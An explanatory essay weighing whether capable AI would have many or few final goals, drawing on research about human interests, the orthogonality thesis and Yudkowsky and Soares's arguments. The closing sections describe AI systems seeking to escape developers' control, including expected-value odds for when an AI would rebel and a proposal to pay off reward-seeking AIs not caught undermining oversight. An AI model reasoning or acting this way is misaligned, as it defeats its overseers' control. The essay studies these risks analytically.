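If all four premises were true, very capable AI would probably have many final goals. Some readers might instead take the evidence to show that more intelligent people have narrower goals, perhaps because future STEM leaders had narrower interests than their classmates. They would need the same premises to conclude that AI will have few final goals.

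If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance that all four were true would be

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24

A low figure here would mean that studies of people give little reason to expect AI to have many final aims. The conclusion could still be true, because AI might have many final aims for reasons that have nothing to do with people.

### Hobbies that serve one aim

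Herbert Simon won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics for research on how organisations make decisions. He also made major contributions to computer science, psychology and philosophy, and he played the piano, composed, drew, painted and played chess. This is a very broad range of activities, but he wrote in his autobiography, "I can always view my hobbies as part of my research" (quoted in Root-Bernstein and Root-Bernstein, 2022, *What many Nobel laureates have in common*).

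If Simon meant this literally, all these pursuits may have served the single aim of understanding how people think. But he also wrote that he could "rationalize" any activity this way, which suggests that he enjoyed the piano first and found the justification later.

Other laureates used their hobbies in their work. Alexis Carrel, who won the medicine prize in 1912, adapted techniques from lace-making and embroidery to transplant surgery. When the playwright Dario Fo was stuck, he sometimes stopped writing and drew the action instead. The Root-Bernsteins report that most laureates have described their hobbies as useful in similar ways. Some may have exaggerated, since interviewers probably hope to hear that a hobby led to the prize. But if these statements are even roughly true, counting laureates' hobbies overstates how many final aims they had.

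### Specialists who run out of time

Specialists can mislead in the opposite direction, because people may give up subjects they still care about. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that nobody is born with knowledge. Each generation of inventors has to learn what earlier ones discovered, at a limited rate and in a limited lifetime, while the amount to learn may keep growing. In his model, the amount an inventor learns is the breadth of her expertise multiplied by the depth of knowledge in her field:

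amount learned = breadth × depth

If the required depth of knowledge doubles and inventors study 50% more, they can cover an area only three-quarters as broad (1.5 ÷ 2) and need colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, and the project stalled until Federico Faggin joined.

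Jones tested the model on American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25, and inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields from one patent to the next. Inventors got their first patent at about 29 in nearly all fields, but the average team had 2.90 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices. This fits his explanation that people study for about as long in every field and specialize more narrowly in the deeper ones.

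All of this could have happened without any change in what inventors wanted. An engineer in 1993 might have loved optics, acoustics and engines as much as her grandfather did, but patented only in optics because learning that field took her until she was 30.

A person's pursuits can be broader or narrower than their final aims, and the size of this mismatch may depend on intelligence. A more intelligent person may find more ways for her hobbies to serve her other aims, which would make her final aims look broader than they are. She may also master two fields in the time others need for one, so her career would reflect more of her interests.

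### Other causes of the pattern

Ability goes with schooling, money and curiosity, and any of these could widen a person's interests. Suppose family background correlated at .35 with both pupils' ability and their overall level of interest, because richer parents pay for more music lessons and trips to museums. Even if ability had no effect on interest, ability and interest would correlate at .35 × .35, or about .12. A fairly modest family influence could therefore produce the entire typical correlation. Wide interests may also raise test scores by enlarging vocabulary.

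The Root-Bernsteins believe that people can learn to combine many fields, partly because some laureates who studied under earlier laureates described learning to do so. They also cite research in which people with two majors in college were more likely to behave creatively or start businesses. The college research is weak evidence about teaching, since students choose whether to take two majors, and those who do were probably more adventurous already. But if teachers can make people broader without making them more intelligent, differences in breadth may depend largely on people's teachers.

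A better test would compare siblings who differ in ability, since they usually share parents, a home and a school. If the more able sibling tended to have more interests, family income could hardly explain the difference, but curiosity still could, because siblings differ in curiosity too.

### Evolved drives and trained ones

People are more alike than they seem. Bostrom gives the example of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem vastly different but whose brains would have looked almost identical. Nearly everyone who has filled in an interest questionnaire has felt hunger, boredom, curiosity and a wish for other people's respect. Intelligence might broaden interests only in creatures with feelings like these. For example, a clever child may solve a puzzle sooner, get bored with it and move on to something else.

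In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI need not share such feelings. They accept that any capable AI has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but argue that it could do this by estimating how useful the information might be, without enjoying the discovery. They imagine a superintelligence that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, never the same one twice, until further improvements became tiny. Then it would keep making the best one until the end of time without getting bored.

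An AI whose only goal was to make cheesecake would seem to have broad goals for its first million years, because it would study every technology that might help and try something new every day.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would most likely get the benefits of curiosity through calculation, but they allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. They also describe an AI with 200 different wants, such as an inhuman sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly. They don't expect an AI's intelligence to determine how many wants it has.

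Current AI systems have a more human starting point. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. Lockwood, who annotated it, quotes a passage in which Amodei says that models inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations from the first stage of training, when they learn from human writing. Amodei says researchers believe that later training mostly selects among these motivations, more than it gives the model an entirely new goal.

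If Amodei is right, AI may have many aims because people do. But a model's aims would then depend on what people wrote and what its developers selected, and a more capable model trained on the same writing wouldn't obviously have more aims. The correlation between ability and interests could still carry over indirectly, because a model playing a brilliant character may give it the interests that writers give brilliant people, whether or not real brilliant people have them. Those interests can be broad in some ways and narrow in others, as with Sherlock Holmes, who plays the violin but doesn't know that the earth goes round the sun.

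The limits that narrow human careers also matter less for AI. Each of the inventors Jones studied had to learn a field from the beginning, whereas a company can copy a trained model along with everything it has learned. A model that knows both law and chemistry didn't have to sacrifice one to make time for the other, so its range of knowledge is very weak evidence about its goals.

The premise would be most likely to hold for an AI made by copying a particular human brain in detail. Bostrom thinks such an AI might inherit the person's motives, but he warns that the copying or later improvements could easily corrupt them.

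### Beyond the human range

A trend in people's interests as IQ rises could stop beyond the human range, just as children eventually stop growing. IQ also cannot be used to extend the trend, because it measures where somebody stands among other people and so has no clear meaning for a system that outperforms everyone.

If such a scale existed, and each standard deviation of ability continued to add 0.12 standard deviations to the overall level of interest, an AI ten standard deviations above the human average in ability would have a level of interest 1.2 standard deviations above average. That is within the ordinary human range, since about one person in nine has at least that much interest.

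Very capable AI may also be able to delete its own goals, which people can't do at will. Bostrom lists several reasons why an AI might change its final goals. It might add keeping its promises to them, to win the trust of others. It might also drop part of a goal if that part took up a lot of storage and would rarely affect a decision. In most cases, though, an AI has a reason to leave its final goals alone, because it is less likely to achieve a goal it has dropped. Studies of schoolchildren can't show which of these tendencies would be strongest.

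Bostrom does allow for one link between intelligence and complex goals. A very unintelligent system may be unable to have very complex goals, because they take up memory and have to guide its decisions. This sets a minimum level of intelligence for complex goals, but even a superintelligence could have a simple goal, such as keeping a room at 20 degrees.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

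Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows almost any final goal at almost any level of intelligence, so a superintelligence could have such a trivial goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but Bostrom points out that the man could still be brilliant at scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

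Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. A goal that took five planets' worth of material to write down, or twenty years to check, would cripple any agent that had it. He therefore defends two more careful versions. The table compares them with Bostrom's version and with a statistical claim that is easily mistaken for the thesis, because statisticians call uncorrelated variables orthogonal.

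| Version | Claim | Would a correlation in people refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom's | Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal | No |
| Armstrong's restricted version | Highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, if the goal is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence | No |
| Armstrong's weaker version | High intelligence puts very little constraint on which of these goals an agent could have | No |
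| Statistical reading | An agent's intelligence is no guide to which goals it probably has | Yes, as a claim about people |

One example is enough to show that something is possible, and correlations allow many exceptions. At a correlation of .12, about 40% of people with an IQ of 130 would have a below-average level of interest. At .60, which is far higher than any correlation between ability and breadth in research on people, about 7% still would.

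Even a perfect correlation in people would not refute the thesis, because the thesis covers every possible mind, and human minds are a small group of similar ones. Similarly, every animal that flies by flapping its wings is made of flesh, but engineers have built flapping machines out of plastic.

Armstrong also uses people as examples. He lists scientists, a stereotype of high intelligence, with very different politics and morals, such as the left-wing Oppenheimer, the right-wing von Neumann, the humanitarian Darwin and the vindictive Newton. He adds that people include saints, serial killers and self-cannibals, and expects that if we could build a human-level AI at all, we could give it any goal a human being has ever had. Such examples show that several combinations of intelligence and morals occur, which is what the thesis requires. They can't show that the two are uncorrelated, since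 anyone could pick a few famous names to suit either view.

Armstrong's theoretical argument begins with AIXI, an idealised agent that gets as much reward as possible from whatever reward signal it receives. Someone could attach the reward to any measurable goal. No real computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design a smaller AI that could exist and would pursue the same goal. To deny the thesis for some goal, a critic would have to say that even this designer would fail, and that a whole society would fail to build such an AI even with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to succeed. Armstrong finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. He thinks the argument makes the thesis more likely but doesn't prove it for the AI that people could actually build.

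None of this shows which goals are likely. A goal can be possible but unlikely, just as a loaded die can land on any of its six faces even if it lands on six nine times out of ten. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same distinction. The thesis implies that some possible AI designs make paperclips and others are nice, but not which of them a researcher would want to build. Armstrong thinks it is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

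Bostrom also believes that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about what is likely, and it needs its own support. Someone could accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect every AI that companies build to have hundreds of aims.

### Critics who link intelligence and goals

Some critics argue that greater intelligence would change an agent's goals in practice. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the usual argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI would need general intelligence, like a person's but greater, to escape human control, but the orthogonality thesis concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a given goal. They think a generally intelligent agent could also reflect on its goals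 and revise them, as people sometimes do. For example, a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and decide to stop.

People do question their goals, but they usually judge one goal by other things they care about. A person devoted to counting grains of sand might stop because she misses her friends or her back hurts. An AI that wanted only to count sand might understand every objection to doing so and still have no reason of its own to stop. If so, an AI with many aims would be more likely to revise them than an AI with one.

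Reflection could also increase or reduce the number of aims a person has. Someone who thinks about ethics might conclude that only pleasure matters, while someone who realises she has neglected everything except her career might take up gardening and spend more time with friends. Even if Müller and Cannon are right that intelligence and goals are linked, we would still not know whether capable AI would have many aims or few.

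The same is true of critics who expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to behave morally. Armstrong describes the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent, to be consistent, must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If the argument were correct and all capable AI systems acted on it, they would share one concern but could have any number of others.

Followers of the philosopher Nick Land appeal to competition instead. They expect AI systems that value their own growing intelligence to outcompete systems with a goal like making paperclips, so that the survivors share a single overriding aim. If they are right, the surviving systems would have narrow goals. But a paperclip maximiser would also have good reason to make itself more intelligent, since that would help it make paperclips, and it is unclear how much of a competitive disadvantage it would face by not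 valuing intelligence for its own sake. One system might also defeat all the others before competition had much time to shape its goals.

### How far a weak finding should change anyone's mind

A finding supports one hypothesis over another if it was more probable on the first than on the second. Suppose somebody thinks it equally likely that very capable AI will have many final aims or few, and then learns that abler pupils have slightly more interests. Suppose also that this finding had a probability of .6 if AI will have many aims, and .5 if it will have few. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of these probabilities:

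1 × (.6 ÷ .5) = 1.2

The odds are now 1.2 to 1, which raises the probability that AI will have many aims from 50% to about 55%. Someone who started at 20% would move to about 23%.

The figures .6 and .5 are only illustrative, but a ratio of about this size follows from how doubtful the premises are. Suppose there is a 24% chance that all four premises are true. If they are, the finding has a probability of .7 under the many-aims hypothesis and .3 under the few-aims hypothesis. If any is false, the finding is irrelevant and has a probability of .5 under both.

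| Hypothesis | Premises true | Premises false | Probability of the finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have many aims | .24 × .7 | .76 × .5 | .548 |
| AI will have few aims | .24 × .3 | .76 × .5 | .452 |

The ratio is again about 1.2. It would be higher if there were good evidence that ability causes people to have more interests, or that AI gets its motives the same way people do.

Five independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would bring even odds to about 2.5 to 1. If all five came from interest questionnaires, though, they would move the odds less, because they would all depend on the same four premises. No number of such findings could show that an AI's goals depend on its ability in the way that a teenager's hobbies might.

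### Whether a dangerous AI needs a simple goal

Evidence that capable minds have many aims would be reassuring if an AI needed a single simple goal to be dangerous. In his essay, Amodei criticises the assumption that AI models must focus on a single narrow goal, and says that Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complex. He still doesn't conclude that AI is safe, and Fortune (2026) notes that he has warned for years about powerful AI escaping human control.

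Yudkowsky's fears don't depend on a simple goal either, since he doubts that most uncontrolled superintelligences would end up making squiggles. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, he and Soares argue that complicated goals would make an AI harder to satisfy. A diver wants only so much oxygen, but she may always want more money, and that one want is enough to make her wants as a whole unlimited. Similarly, an AI might satisfy 99 of its aims with the energy from one power station and still want the rest of the universe for the hundredth.

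The more aims an AI has, the more likely it is that at least one has no limit. If each aim had an independent 5% chance of having no limit, the chance that an AI had at least one such aim would be 5% with one aim, 64% with 20 aims and over 99% with 100. An AI with 100 aims could then behave almost exactly like an AI with one, because nearly everything it did would serve the aim it could never satisfy.

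Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a single modest goal would be safe either. An AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep using energy to become more certain that the car was red, and build defences against anyone painting it blue. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they say the argument about adding up wants simplifies a deeper reason that is harder to convey.

The argument shows that an AI would probably want more, but not how much it would risk or sacrifice to get it. Most people would like more money, for example, but very few rob banks for it. An AI with many aims might hold back because getting more would conflict with some of the others, such as keeping its word.

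Having many aims also makes it more likely that one of them favours people. If each aim had a 5% chance of being a wish to keep humanity alive, 20 aims would again give a 64% chance of at least one such wish. A critic replying to *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even a faint wish of this kind could be enough. The critic estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost entirely safe from human interference using much less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that to avoid killing people they hardly care about. But the critic notes that a faint wish for people to die could be just as decisive.

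Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. They argue that its other preferences would distort a weak preference for preserving humanity. It might keep people but alter them to suit itself, much as a conservationist might alter mosquitoes to stop them killing children. It might also count every animal equally as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous animals. Even an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might have people live the same perfect day for ever.

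These examples are not meant as predictions, so they don't show how likely a bad outcome is. But they do show that a long list of aims can leave out something important, and that sharing most human values may not be enough.

Some AI aims would be easy for developers to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a high score from whatever grades its work. This want is like hunger, which is harmless in people who can get food honestly but might lead almost anyone to steal if they couldn't. The proposal is to give the AI a high score as long as nobody catches it undermining the developers' control.

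Suppose this gives the AI 99% of what it could hope to gain by taking control, and it is 95% sure the developers will keep their promise. If a failed attempt would leave it with nothing, rebelling would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above .99 × .95, or about 94%. If it were getting only 20%, rebelling would be the better choice at any chance above 19%.

This works much less well for an AI with mixed motives. If 90% of an AI's motivation came from wants that are easy to satisfy and 10% from a wish for power, satisfying the easy wants would leave it free to work for power. The post compares this to a government that feeds people determined to overthrow it, which gives them more time to organise. But the AI would still risk losing its regular supply of high scores, so it would be more afraid of getting caught than an AI that wanted only power.

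So it is more useful for developers to know whether any of an AI's aims is ambitious than how many aims it has. Asking the AI may not be enough to find out. In one conversation described in the post, Claude Opus 4.6 was offered a choice of rewards and refused to choose. In another, it reluctantly picked a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more if it completed the task.
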